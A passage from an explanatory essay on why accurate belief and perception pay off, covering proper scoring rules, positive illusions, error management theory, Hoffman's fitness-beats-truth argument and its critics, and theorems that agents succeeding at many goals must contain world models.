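If every threshold has the same weight, *w*(*t*) = 1, these equal (1 − *x*)²/2 and *x*²/2, half the Brier score. If the weight is 1/[*t*(1 − *t*)], they equal −ln *x* and −ln(1 − *x*), the logarithmic score. In *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989), Schervish proved that a single method of comparing forecasters includes all proper scoring rules and all simple two-way decisions as special cases. On Levinstein's reading, the expected loss that a practically rational agent assigns to a belief is itself a proper score.

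This explains why the Brier and logarithmic scores can rank the same forecasters differently. When the chance of rain is really 80%, someone who says 99% makes the wrong choice in decisions with thresholds between 0.8 and 0.99, while someone who says 50% does so for thresholds between 0.5 and 0.8. The logarithmic score penalizes the 99% forecast more heavily because it gives much more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

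It also explains why the report was worthless. For someone who will only ever decide whether to cross this bridge, all the weight falls on the threshold of 0.75, so a belief of 70% is exactly as good as one of 50%. A rule that gives some weight to every range of thresholds is strictly proper, which means that the right probability scores better on average than any other. So the more varied the decisions a person expects to face, the stronger her practical reason to be accurate across the whole range of probabilities. Levinstein does not claim that this is the only reason to value accuracy, and philosophers who value it for its own sake would reject his starting point. But they need another way to explain why accuracy shouldn't be measured by the plain distance between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggeration.

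### Paying to know, and being known to know

These results assume that a belief affects a person's outcomes only through the acts she chooses. They also leave out the time and effort a belief requires. If waiting for the report lowers the traveller's payoff by 2, the perfect report is still worth having but the 80% one isn't. Remembering information and attending to it also take effort, so an agent with limited time will do better to ignore many truths she could have learned.

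Knowing more can also make an outcome worse. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who can first find out who the villain is without effort or expense. If she found out, she would choose the biography and enjoy it less than she would have enjoyed the novel unspoiled. She is right not to look, because her enjoyment of the novel depends on not knowing who the villain is.

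Better information can leave you worse off when the people you deal with know you have it. Suppose a used car is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one is worth 8 to its seller and 10 to a buyer, and a bad one is worth 0 to the seller and 2 to the buyer. If neither knows which it is, they can trade at 5, and the seller gains 1 on average. Now suppose the seller has the car inspected, and the buyer knows about the inspection but not the result. He reasons that at a price of 5 she would sell only a bad car, so he offers 1. She accepts if the car is bad and keeps it if it is good, and her average gain falls to 0.5.

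If she had inspected the car secretly, she could have sold it for 5 if it was bad and kept it if it was good, for an average gain of 2.5. Knowing the car's quality left her worse off only because the buyer changed his offer. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that when someone acquires information, other people's responses can leave people worse off. Good's theorem doesn't apply in such cases because looking changes the options.

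### Confidence that helps to make itself true

William James wrote of a climber in the Alps who can escape only by a dangerous leap, and who is more likely to make it if he believes he can. Suppose he has a 90% chance if he is confident and a 30% chance if he doubts himself. Believing that his chance is 90% or that it is 30% would be accurate once he held that belief, so he can choose the more useful one without giving up accuracy.

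An inaccurate belief can be more useful than an accurate one when confidence raises the chance of success, but not by enough to make the belief true. Suppose a climber's chance of survival is 0.4 plus half his confidence that he will survive. If his confidence is 0.8, his chance is also 0.8, so his belief is accurate. If his confidence is 1, his chance is 0.9, so he is overconfident but more likely to survive.

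A climber who has to jump a gap does better if he falsely believes he is certain to clear it, but the same belief may hurt a climber who has a choice. If clearing the gap is worth 10, falling costs 190 and staying put is worth 0, nobody should jump with less than a 95% chance of success. A climber who judges his chances accurately stays where he is, while one who is certain of success jumps and, if his real chance is 90%, loses 10 on average. Ideally he would use an accurate belief to decide and an exaggerated one if he then had to jump, but people usually can't change their beliefs at will.

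Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued in *Illusion and Well-Being* (1988) that most people have an unrealistically high opinion of themselves, exaggerate their control over events and are too optimistic about their future. In their view, these mild positive illusions make people happier, more productive and better able to care about others.

Later researchers questioned both the evidence that people hold such illusions and the claim that the illusions benefit them. It is hard to show that people are under an illusion without an independent measure of the truth. If a small minority bears most of the risk of a disease, most people are right to think their own risk is below average. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that statistical effects of this kind could account for much of the apparent optimism. Richard Robins and Jennifer Beer reported in 2001 that students who overrated their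 academic ability felt better at first but lost self-esteem over their time at college, and did not get better grades. Taylor and Brown had also relied on experiments in which depressed people judged their own control over events more accurately than others did, but Amelia Dev and colleagues failed to reproduce that finding in 2022.

Even if positive illusions make people happier, that would not show that they improve people's choices. Someone might enjoy an inflated view of her business and still lose money by investing in it. Whether the illusion left her better off overall would depend on how many important decisions she based on it.

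### Acting as if the stick were a snake

Some mistakes do much more harm than others. Suppose a walker sees a shape in the grass that might be a snake. If it is a snake and she doesn't jump away, she loses 20 units. If it is a stick and she jumps, she loses 1. If *p* is the probability of a snake, she should jump when 20*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is when *p* is above 1/21 (about 4.8%). If she follows this rule, most of her jumps may well be at sticks.

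Martie Haselton and David Buss built their error management theory on this asymmetry in 2000. They argued that if one kind of error was reliably more harmful than the other over evolutionary history, natural selection would have biased minds towards the less harmful one. In courtship, their main example, they found that men rated women's sexual interest higher than women did, and that women rated men's interest in commitment lower than men did. On their account, a missed opportunity was worse for men than a rejection, and misplaced trust was worse for women than excessive caution.

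But people can act in a biased way without having biased beliefs. Imagine that one walker has accurate beliefs and jumps whenever the probability of a snake is above 1/21. Another multiplies the true odds by 20, so she believes the probability is 69% when it is really 10%, and she jumps whenever she thinks a snake is more likely than not. Both jump on exactly the same occasions, so natural selection could not favor one over the other based on their jumping.

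The two walkers behave differently when the costs change. Suppose both put on thick boots, so that a bite costs only 2. The accurate walker raises her threshold to 1/3 and stops jumping at 10% chances. The other still thinks a snake is more likely than not, so she jumps. If she starts to weigh costs as well, her choices get worse because she allows for the danger twice. With the original costs, she would then jump whenever the true probability passed 1 in 401. Her exaggerated belief will also mislead her in other decisions that depend on it, such as whether to warn people off the path. Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson made the distinction between biased behaviour and biased belief central to their 2010 criticism of error management theory.

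A defender of the theory can answer that this reply assumes belief and action are separate parts of the mind. Real minds may be unable to store an accurate probability separately from the harm each mistake would do, and consult both in the fraction of a second before a snake strikes. It may have been easier for evolution to make sticks look like snakes. Haselton and Buss's evidence also came from what people said about others' intentions, with nothing at stake in the answer, so it is not simply evidence of cautious behaviour. But Haselton and Buss could not observe those intentions directly, and the women may have understated their interest.

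Everyday experience offers some evidence that people can act in ways that don't match their beliefs. A visitor to a tall building may believe that its glass floor is perfectly safe and still be unable to step onto it. Here fear produces the caution, and the belief stays accurate. How often this happens is an empirical question, because comparing the harms and benefits of cautious behaviour shows that it was worth having, but not which mechanism produced it.

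### Could false beliefs be adaptations?

In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett looked for false beliefs that natural selection had favoured for their own sake. They excluded the many false beliefs that are accidents, which come from a breakdown, as delusions do, or from a working mind that had poor information. To qualify, a belief had to have been systematically useful in the past, not just a lucky mistake. It also had to be a real belief rather than a policy of acting cautiously, and it could not be a by-product of some other useful bias. Of all the candidates they examined, they accepted only positive illusions. Even that conclusion now looks doubtful given later findings about positive illusions, although the example of the climber shows that such a belief is possible in principle.

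A computer simulation suggests another way that false beliefs can be useful. In *Evolving useful delusions*, Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz (2014) had 500 simulated agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma on a network where each agent had three neighbours. In this game, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. Each agent inherited its own, possibly false, beliefs about the payoffs and chose the action that seemed best according to them. The true payoffs determined which agents reproduced.

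When cooperating gave the partner about four times what the cooperator gave up, most agents came to hold beliefs about the payoffs that made cooperation the only sensible choice. None of them ended up with a true picture of the game. When the partner gained only about twice what the cooperator gave up, most agents evolved a roughly correct picture and cooperated much less. So false beliefs about payoffs can spread, and a population that has them can be better off.

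However, these agents may not have been mistaken about anything. An agent that knew the true payoffs but cared about its neighbours would act the same way. Kaznatcheev and colleagues allow that the "perceived" payoffs might represent emotional biases, such as a dislike of inequality. In that case, the agents evolved different goals, and their beliefs about the world could have been accurate.

### Why prefer truth to usefulness?

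Stephen Stich asked in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990) whether we have any good reason to want our beliefs to be true. He described a man named Harry who believes, correctly, that his flight leaves at a certain time. He catches it, and it crashes. If he had believed that it left an hour later, he would have missed it and lived. If beliefs are only tools for getting what we want, it seems that we should want the ones that work, whether or not they are true. (*Against the Truth Norm* attacks the ideal from another side, and denies that anyone ought to believe all and only truths even where practical benefits don't matter.)

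Harry could not have used this advice. To pick out the false belief that would have saved him, he would have had to know that the plane was going to crash, and then he could have saved himself without a false belief about the timetable. Aiming at accuracy is the better policy for someone who can't tell in advance which false beliefs will help and doesn't know which decisions are coming. A false probability may do as well as the true one for a particular decision, but in Schervish's averages it can't have a lower expected loss over any mixture of decisions, as long as the belief matters only through the choices it leads to.

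This reply does not resolve Stich's deeper worry. A belief can be true or false only if something connects a brain state to a state of the world. Philosophers disagree about what this connection is, and Stich argued that there are many possible ones, each defining a different property, which he called truth, truth\*, truth\*\* and so on. The property we happen to call "truth" might have no practical advantage over the others. If a belief could be true\* but not true and still lead to the same acts with the same results, its owner would have no practical reason to care about the difference. On the instrumental case, she has a reason to avoid errors that could affect the outcome of a decision she might face, but no reason to prefer one account of what her beliefs are about over another if the difference between them could not affect any such outcome.

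## Does evolution favour seeing the world as it is?

The philosopher W. V. Quine remarked in 1969 that creatures whose inductions keep going wrong tend to die before they can reproduce. An induction is an inference from past cases to new ones, as when a bird falls ill after eating a red berry and then avoids other red berries. If so, we descend from animals whose inductions were mostly right, and we have probably inherited senses and habits of thought that fit the world.

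Many vision scientists have reasoned in the same way about perception. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, quotes several of them, including Stephen Palmer, who wrote in a 1999 textbook that vision is useful because it is accurate. Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote the paper, used to agree. In a short essay for Edge, he recalls thinking that non-veridical perception could be of no use. (A veridical representation shows the world as it is, at least in the distinctions and relations it draws.) He now believes that perception is useful because it is not veridical.

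Hoffman's alternative is the interface theory of perception, which compares the things we perceive to icons on a computer's desktop. The icon for a letter may be blue and sit in the top corner of the screen, but the file has no colour and isn't in the top corner of the computer. The icon is useful because it lets you open the letter without knowing anything about circuits. Hoffman thinks that colours, solid objects and even space and time are like these icons. On his view, evolution has given us interface representations, which mark only differences in payoff and hide the world's structure.

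*The Interface Theory of Perception* gives the example of a beetle species whose males try to mate with beer bottles. The males recognised females by a few crude cues, which worked well until people began leaving bottles in their habitat. The example shows that crude cues can be enough for one task in one environment, but it takes a more general argument to show that all perception works this way.

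### Simulated animals compete for territory

*Natural selection and veridical perceptions* (Mark, Marion and Hoffman, 2010) describes simulations in which animals compete in pairs. In the simplest version, there are three territories, each holding between 1 and 100 units of food. One animal chooses a territory, then the other chooses from the remaining two. Animals that collect more food leave more descendants with the same way of perceiving. An animal with the "truth" strategy sees the exact amount of food in each territory. One with the "simple" strategy sees green if the amount is above some threshold and red if it isn't. The truth animal needs more time and energy to see, so the simple animal chooses first. For most thresholds, the simple animals drove the truth animals to extinction.

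A follower of Quine can easily accept this result. The simple animals' perceptions are incomplete but true, because every green territory has more food than every red one.

Mark and colleagues then changed the payoffs so that more was not always better. They give the example of a thirsty mouse, for which a little dew might be worth more than a large lake. The payoff now followed a bell curve that peaked at 50 units. Three strategies competed, and the truth strategy again distinguished all 100 amounts. A "critical realist" animal saw three colours, which stood for low, middling and high amounts. An "interface" animal also saw three colours, but one stood for the best amounts, another for amounts somewhat too low or too high, and the last for both extremes. The table shows what each strategy earned on average when information was free.

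| Strategy | Against critical realist | Against interface | Against truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 65.72 | 64.46 | 63.43 |
| Interface | 63.19 | 61.77 | 60.83 |
| Critical realist | 60.15 | 59.05 | 58.11 |

When Mark and colleagues deducted nothing for information, the truth animals earned the most against every rival, unsurprisingly, since an animal can always ignore information it doesn't need. The interface animals won only when the deduction for each bit exceeded about 4.3% of the truth animals' average earnings. In more complicated worlds a smaller deduction was enough, 2.8% with 30 territories and 0.5% with 30 resources in each territory.

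The comparison between the two three-colour strategies, which require the same resources, matters more for Hoffman's theory. The interface animals earned about three units more than the critical realists did against every rival. An animal with only three colours did better when the colours showed differences in payoff than when they kept the amounts in order.

Mark and colleagues caution that their simulations show natural selection *can* drive veridical perceptions to extinction, not that it always does. Hoffman made a stronger claim in a 2016 article, also called *The Interface Theory of Perception*: veridical perceptions are never fitter than equally complex ones tuned to fitness. For a single kind of payoff, this is nearly true by definition, because if only payoff counts, a perception tuned to anything else can at best do equally well.

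### The fitness-beats-truth theorem

Prakash and colleagues give an argument that doesn't depend on the details of a simulation. A perceptual map determines which percept, or sensory state, each state of the world produces. Several states can produce the same percept, so an animal that sees green can't be sure which state it faces. But if it knows how common each state is and how often each one produces green, it can use Bayes's rule to work out the probability of each. A fitness function gives the payoff each state would bring the animal, given its present condition and the kind of action it is considering. The animal must choose among several territories, each of which produces a percept.

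Two strategies compete, and both use the same perceptual map, probabilities and payoffs:

- The truth strategy finds the single most probable state behind each percept, looks up the payoff in that state, and chooses the percept with the highest payoff.
- The fitness-only strategy averages the payoffs of all the states behind each percept, weighted by their probabilities, and chooses the percept with the highest average.

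Suppose option 1 yields 5 in its most probable state, which has probability 0.5, and nothing otherwise. Option 2 always yields 4. The truth strategy treats option 1 as worth 5, chooses it, and gets 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 on average. The fitness-only strategy compares 2.5 with 4, chooses option 2, and gets 4. In Prakash and colleagues' example, the truth strategy overlooks a one-in-five chance of an extremely nourishing food and averages 5, while the fitness-only strategy averages 6.6.

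Part of the proof is immediate. The fitness-only strategy chooses the highest average payoff by definition, so the truth strategy's choice can't have a higher one, and it has an equally high one only if both strategies choose equally good percepts. It remains to work out how often they choose the same percept. Prakash and colleagues count the possible pairs of choices and conclude that, over all possible payoffs and prior probabilities, fitness-only strictly dominates truth with a probability of at least

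(*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1)

where *n* is the number of percepts. This gives 50% for 5 percepts, 80% for 11 and 98% for 101.

The count treats the two choices as unrelated, although both depend on the same payoffs. If the most probable state is very probable, its payoff largely determines the average, and the strategies will usually agree. If only one state could produce each percept, the strategies would always agree, however many percepts there were. The formula is reasonable only for a world where the payoff in the most probable state is almost unrelated to the payoffs in other states that look the same. In nature, similar states usually have similar payoffs. For example, slightly saltier water is usually only slightly better or worse for a frog's eggs.

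### What the truth strategy leaves out

An animal that cared only about having accurate beliefs would believe that option 1 had a 50% chance of being in its most probable state and a 50% chance of being in some other state. It would not conclude that the state was the most probable one. If it then had to choose, it could work out that option 1 was worth 2.5 and take option 2.

This is what the fitness-only strategy does. Prakash and colleagues define it as using the probabilities of all the possible states of the world. So the winner is the agent in Good's theorem, who maximizes expected utility, and here her probabilities are also accurate. The loser has the same probabilities but acts as if the most probable state were certain, like a walker who ignores a 10% chance of a snake. Because both strategies use the same perceptual map, the contest can't show which perceptual maps will evolve.

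Hoffman and his colleagues answer that they put both strategies in this framework only so that the strategies could compete on equal terms. They think it is a mistake to regard perception as inference about an objective world. The abstract of the published version, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), presents the theorem as showing what follows if one assumes that perception is such an inference. But someone who makes this assumption need not adopt the truth strategy. Prakash and colleagues chose it because it is most likely to identify the actual state, and they note that other ways of counting errors lead to other estimates.

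They have a better reply. An animal doesn't have to calculate anything to follow the fitness-only strategy, because natural selection could have built in a value of 2.5 for the first percept and 4 for the second. Such an animal would have an interface and no beliefs about the states behind it. It would do well until the payoffs changed. Suppose that in the breeding season the payoff from one state rises from 5 to 12. Option 1 is now worth 6 on average, but the animal still prefers option 2. An animal that knew the probabilities of the states could recalculate with the new payoff and switch to option 1.

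Prakash and colleagues say that the theorem also covers changing payoffs, because both strategies face the same payoffs at every moment. But they assume that the fitness-only animal always knows the current payoffs and can average them, which requires the probabilities of the states.

*On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) calls the theorem's basic result circular, since it amounts to saying that evolution favours whatever improves fitness. A critic on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) points out that the interface strategy also represents something veridically, namely payoffs. Hoffman's side can answer that payoffs aren't part of the world as it is in itself, because they also depend on the animal. A carcass will feed a lion but not a rabbit. That is true, but the carcass would feed the lion whether or not the lion perceived it. The more serious problem with perceiving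 only payoffs is that an animal can't tell apart things that are equally good or bad for it in different ways.

Hoffman, Singh and Prakash have also been accused of rejecting versions of veridical perception that nobody holds. In the Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, they reply that their simulations covered every possible definition of veridical perception, and that no perception meeting any of these definitions could compete with an interface sufficiently tuned to fitness. Yet in the 2010 simulations, animals that saw exact amounts beat the interface animals when information carried no penalty. An interface with 100 categories could have matched them but not beaten them.

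*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* argues for Hoffman's conclusion without using the truth strategy. Suppose a pool can have ten levels of salinity, each with a different payoff. If we assigned the payoffs at random, the chance that they would rise steadily with salinity would be 1 in 10!, or about 1 in 3.6 million. An animal that perceived only payoffs would then almost certainly fail to perceive the levels in order. The paper considers order and three other kinds of mathematical structure, but leaves distance and several others for later work. Omitting distance matters because payoffs in nature are not random. A bell-shaped payoff scrambles the order of the levels, but neighbouring levels still have similar payoffs.

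### A frog with two things to do

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, describe a frog whose eggs hatch only in water that is neither too salty nor too fresh. If the frog did nothing but lay eggs, it could manage without telling very fresh water from very salty water, since both are equally bad. But suppose it also eats fly larvae, and the most nutritious ones live in fresh water. The payoffs might look like this:

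| Goal | Very fresh | Fresh | Medium | Salty | Very salty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laying eggs | 0 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Finding food | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

An interface for egg-laying produces the same percept for both extremes. But when the frog is hungry, one extreme is the best water and the other is worthless.

The frog could escape the problem if its perception changed with its goals, so that the same pool looked one way when it was hungry and another when it was ready to breed. Berke and colleagues think human perception, at least, doesn't work like this. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal, and they still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. If knowledge can't change how the lines look, perhaps goals can't either. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that this view is controversial, so they present their argument as conditional on it.

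To test the effect of having several goals, Berke and colleagues adapted the kind of simulation that Hoffman's group had used. Each simulation had 1,000 agents and 11 resources, numbered 1 to 11. An agent saw each resource as red or green, in an inherited pattern that it could not change. In each of 100 rounds, it knew which payoffs currently applied, worked out whether red or green resources were worth more on average, and took one of that colour. Agents that earned more tended to leave more copies of themselves, with occasional mutations, over 1,500 generations. Berke and colleagues counted a pattern as veridical if it preserved order, meaning that the red resources were all numbered higher or all numbered lower than the green ones. Only about 1% of the possible patterns meet this condition. They excluded payoffs that only rose or only fell as the resource number increased, because an interface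 would then automatically be veridical.

A veridical pattern came to dominate in 8% of simulations with one set of payoffs, 12% with five sets, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. But an animal doesn't need hundreds of goals for this to happen. Berke and colleagues drew the payoffs at random, so many sets were alike. When they used only two sets, veridical patterns won in about 10% of simulations if the sets were almost identical, in 91% if they overlapped by about half, and in all of them if they overlapped by about a tenth.

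Selection favoured the veridical patterns because neighbouring resources had similar payoffs in every task. A colour that covers a run of neighbours is therefore fairly informative for any task, while a colour that covers both ends of the scale is informative only for some. Berke and colleagues accept that if neighbouring resources had unrelated payoffs, selection would not favour any particular pattern. They also define "veridical" weakly enough to include an agent that sees only whether a resource is above or below 5, which tells it very little about the world.

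### Which distinctions does selection keep?

In 2012 Hoffman and Manish Singh wrote that there was "no principled reason why" an animal with many goals should come to perceive the truth, but they left the question open until someone worked out detailed mathematical models. Dalla Riva works out such a model in *Between Interface and Truth*, a preprint from March 2026.

In this model, an animal has one fixed way of sorting states of the world into percepts and a range of tasks, some more common or more important than others. For each task, it has to estimate the value of the state it faces, knowing only the percept. Dalla Riva measures how much two states differ for the animal by the average squared difference in their values:

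σ²(*a*, *b*) = average over tasks of (value of *a* − value of *b*)²

If the frog lays eggs and looks for food equally often, very fresh and very salty water differ by ½ × 0² + ½ × 10² = 50. Medium and salty water differ by only ½ × 4² + ½ × 2² = 10.

The main theorem is that an animal can estimate every value without error if and only if it never gives the same percept to two states that its tasks distinguish, meaning two states with σ² above zero. For egg-laying alone, the frog would need only three percepts, because very fresh and very salty water could share one, and fresh and salty water could share another. With both tasks, it needs all five. It still doesn't have to perceive differences that affect neither task, such as whether the rock under the pool is granite or slate. Another task may add to the distinctions the frog needs, but can't remove any.

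An animal with too few percepts for all its tasks does best with the grouping that gives the smallest average error. Suppose the five kinds of water are equally common and the frog can have only three percepts. The grouping that was perfect for egg-laying has an average squared error of 6.8 over the two tasks. If the frog keeps the two extremes separate and merges the three kinds of water in between, the error falls to 2.93, the lowest possible with three percepts. This grouping also keeps the levels of salinity in order. Dalla Riva proves that, in a standard model of mutation and selection, a large population will converge on the best grouping that mutations can reach.

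Common and important tasks have more influence on the result. Dalla Riva's example is a bird of prey that distinguishes movements finely but the textures of stationary objects poorly. This is the best use of limited senses for an animal that lives by hunting, though Hoffman might call it a distortion.

The model exaggerates how much an animal needs to perceive, because it measures how accurately the animal estimates values, whereas selection acts on the animal's behaviour. The model treats two pools worth 9 and 10 as different, but a frog that would lay its eggs in the first one it found gains nothing by telling them apart. The traveller likewise gained nothing from the 70% report, because it never changed her route.

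Even an animal with one goal may need more than an interface. The psychologist Barton Anderson argued in 2015, as Dalla Riva recounts, that Hoffman had considered how species adapt over many generations but ignored how animals adjust their behaviour within their own lives. If the frog were in a creek that gets saltier towards the sea and perceived only that the water was bad, it wouldn't know which way to swim. It could try one direction and turn back if the water got worse, but a frog that perceived salinity could set off the right way at once.

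The philosopher Manolo Martínez made a related objection in 2019, arguing that Hoffman's reasoning works for animals that respond to a single cue but fails for those that have to combine different kinds of information. Suppose the eggs need salty water when it is cold and fresh water when it is warm, and all four combinations are equally common. Then neither salinity nor temperature alone carries any information about the payoff. A sense organ that responds only to salinity can indicate how salty the water is, but the frog has to combine this with the temperature to find out whether the water is good for its eggs.

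### Accuracy relative to an animal's tasks

Hoffman is right that selection can't favour perceiving a difference that never affects an animal's fitness, and that an animal with one narrow task may do best with an interface. Berke and colleagues concede that his theory may describe a dung beetle, which perhaps has only one use for its ball of dung. But a person looking at a branch may want firewood, a weapon or a walking stick, and an interface designed for one of these purposes would be a poor guide to the others. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) similarly argues that shortcuts are enough in some cases, but that vision requires a veridical internal model.

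Selection therefore favours accuracy relative to an organism's tasks, within the limits set by the resources needed to gather information and the number of percepts the organism can have. Quine's remark holds for the inductions that an animal's life depends on. It gives us no reason to trust our inductions about subjects that made no difference to our ancestors, and very little reason to trust our perception of distinctions that weren't useful enough to them to justify the resources needed to perceive them.

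Berke and colleagues go too far when they conclude that people "perceive the world as it is". Their agents preserved only the order of the resources, and a match in structure does not show what the resources are made of. All these models, including Hoffman's, also assume a world whose states have definite payoffs, so none of them can be evidence that such a world exists.

### Does Hoffman's conclusion undermine his argument?

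Prakash and colleagues conclude that we have no logical basis for thinking that the objective world contains three-dimensional objects. Hoffman goes further and holds that objects don't exist unless somebody perceives them. But biologists learned about evolution by looking at fossils, finches and fruit flies. If these are only icons, it is unclear why we should believe the theory his argument starts from. Allan (2022), in *Hoffman's Conscious Realism*, lists self-refutation among the most serious problems with Hoffman's view, and the Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* calls the thesis self-contradictory.

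Hoffman can answer this charge, because he can use the theory of evolution without believing it. Bertrand Russell argued in 1940 that naive realism, the view that things are just as they seem, leads to physics, and that physics, if true, shows naive realism to be false. He concluded that naive realism is false. Similarly, Hoffman could argue that if perception is veridical, then evolutionary biology is true, and that if evolutionary biology is true, then perception is not veridical. It follows that perception is not veridical, whether or not evolution happened. The weak point is the premise that evolution leads to non-veridical perception. Berke et al. and Dalla Riva give good reasons to reject that premise for creatures with many tasks and fixed senses, at least when it concerns the perception of structure.

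Prakash and colleagues say they assume only universal Darwinism, the abstract theory that selection will act on anything that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits. This theory doesn't mention animals, genes or space, so it could be true even if none of them existed. But it implies nothing about human eyes until we specify how payoffs vary, what resources it takes to gather information and how many tasks we have. Prakash and colleagues supply some of this themselves, using facts that people learned by observing animals and water. They argue that payoffs are often highest at intermediate amounts because organisms have to keep their internal conditions steady, and note that an animal can die of thirst with too little water and drown in too much.

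Hoffman could reply that such observations are reliable about how our icons behave, but not about what lies behind them. Someone who drags a file to the bin can predict that it will disappear from the desktop without knowing anything about circuits. But then the facts about thirst and drowning are facts about icons, and so is anything that follows from them. To reach the conclusion he wants about the reality behind the icons, Hoffman has to assume that biologists' findings about payoffs also hold for that reality. If they do, we have already learned something about it through observation.

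## Must an agent that succeeds at many tasks have an accurate world model?

The frog simulations showed that natural selection often favours perception that preserves the world's order. A stronger claim is that nothing can succeed without a model of what it deals with. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to prove this for regulators, which respond to a system to keep its outcomes steady. They concluded that a brain must form a model of its environment, so far as it is successful and efficient at keeping its owner alive.

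Suppose a heating system detects whether the weather is cold, mild or hot, and responds by heating the house, cooling it or doing nothing. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome, here the indoor temperature, which is zero if the temperature is always the same and rises as it becomes less predictable. On cold days, the system sometimes heats the house to 20 degrees and sometimes only to 18. If 20 degrees is the more common temperature overall, the system could lower the entropy by heating to 20 more often, so it isn't yet the best possible regulator. Therefore, if the best regulator has several responses to the same weather, they all produce the same indoor temperature, and it could use just one of them and do equally well. Conant and Ashby call the resulting rule, which assigns one response to each kind of weather, a model.

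This rule is much less than a world model. Someone who had it would know what the heating system does on a cold day, but not whether tomorrow will be cold or what would happen if the heating failed. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the rule could assign the same response to every state. In a cellar that stays at 12 degrees all year, a heating system that is permanently off would count as a model of the weather. A system that kept a house at a constant 40 degrees would also count as a perfect regulator, because entropy doesn't depend on whether the outcome is good. Conant and Ashby's title also overstates their result, since they allow that some of the best regulators are not models, though they consider these unnecessarily complex.

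### How choices between goals reveal probabilities

Richens and colleagues considered agents that succeed at many different goals, rather than agents that keep outcomes steady. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always observes the current state and can get from any state to any other. Each action in a given state has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state, and a world model is an estimate of all these probabilities.

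The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions deterministically. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* steps, or a choice between several such sequences. A step might be to reach a certain state eventually or to be in a certain state next. The agent's failure rate, δ, limits its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible performance. With δ = 0.5, it achieves each goal of up to *n* steps at least half as often as the best possible agent would.

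Suppose a robot works in a warehouse with a door that sticks. Each push opens the door with probability 0.5, and an open door later swings shut. We don't know this probability and want to infer it from the robot's choices, so we give the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can press a red button and then have the door open on at most *k* of its next 25 pushes, or press a green button and then have the door open on more than *k*. The robot can't change how often the door opens, so the best it can do is press the button for the more probable result and keep going back to push. The goal has 51 steps, one for the button and two for each push.

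We then vary *k*. The table shows the values at which the robot's choice changes.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Best button | Buttons allowed if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.2% | 78.8% | Green | Green |
| 11 | 34.5% | 65.5% | Green | Either |
| 12 | 50.0% | 50.0% | Either | Either |
| 13 | 65.5% | 34.5% | Red | Either |
| 14 | 78.8% | 21.2% | Red | Red |

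A robot with a failure rate of zero first presses red when *k* is 12 or 13. Dividing by 25 gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52 for the probability that a push opens the door. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 can press the worse button if its result is at least half as likely as the better button's, so it may first press red at any *k* from 11 to 14. Its estimate then lies between 0.44 and 0.56.

Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate of any transition probability *P* is never more than

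√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

This limit is √(0.5/50) = 0.10 when *P* = 0.5, *n* = 51 and δ = 0, and √(0.5/25), or about 0.14, when δ = 0.5. The actual errors in the example are smaller because the limit must hold in every case. With δ = 0.9 the limit rises to 0.32, but it falls back to 0.10 if the robot does as well on goals of 501 steps. An agent that usually fails where the best agent would succeed can therefore still have an accurate model, provided it maintains its success rate on very long goals.

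The method needs many values of *k*. The traveller deciding whether to cross the bridge had a single threshold of 75%, so her choice showed only whether her probability was above or below it. Each value of *k* sets a different threshold, and the choices at all these thresholds together confine the probability to a narrow range.

The robot's world model can still leave out rare events. If one push in a hundred brings the door down, the limit on the error is 0.02, twice the probability of a collapse. The robot would press red even at *k* = 0, because the chance of no collapse in 25 pushes is 78%. It would do the same for any probability of collapse below about 2.7%. It could therefore be the best possible agent for these goals and still treat a collapse as impossible, even though one could seriously injure someone standing under the door.

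Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no such model if its goals concern only the immediate result of its next action. To open a door with its next action, a robot needs information only about whether a push is more likely to work than a kick. It would push if the probability of success were 90% for a push and 20% for a kick, and also if they were 6% and 5%. Even if the robot always chooses correctly, its choices can't be used to bound any single transition probability.

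The main theorem guarantees nothing about an agent that fails completely at even one of the goals the theorem covers, and any real agent probably would. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals however much they were trained, but the average error in the recovered probabilities was still low. It shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the length of the longest goals the agents could handle with an average regret of at most 0.04. So the method can work despite some complete failures, at least in an environment this small.

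### Changed environments

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) considered an agent whose goal stays the same while its environment changes.

The fruit grower faces this problem if she reads a thermometer to decide whether to spray. If she learns that her thermometer has started to read five degrees too high, a reading of 3 degrees means that the air is at −2, so she should spray. If she learns instead that the air is five degrees warmer than usual, a reading of 3 still means that the air is at 3, so she doesn't need to spray. To get both cases right, she has to know that air temperature affects the reading and not the other way round. She can't learn this from her past records, because they show only that low readings and cold air go together.

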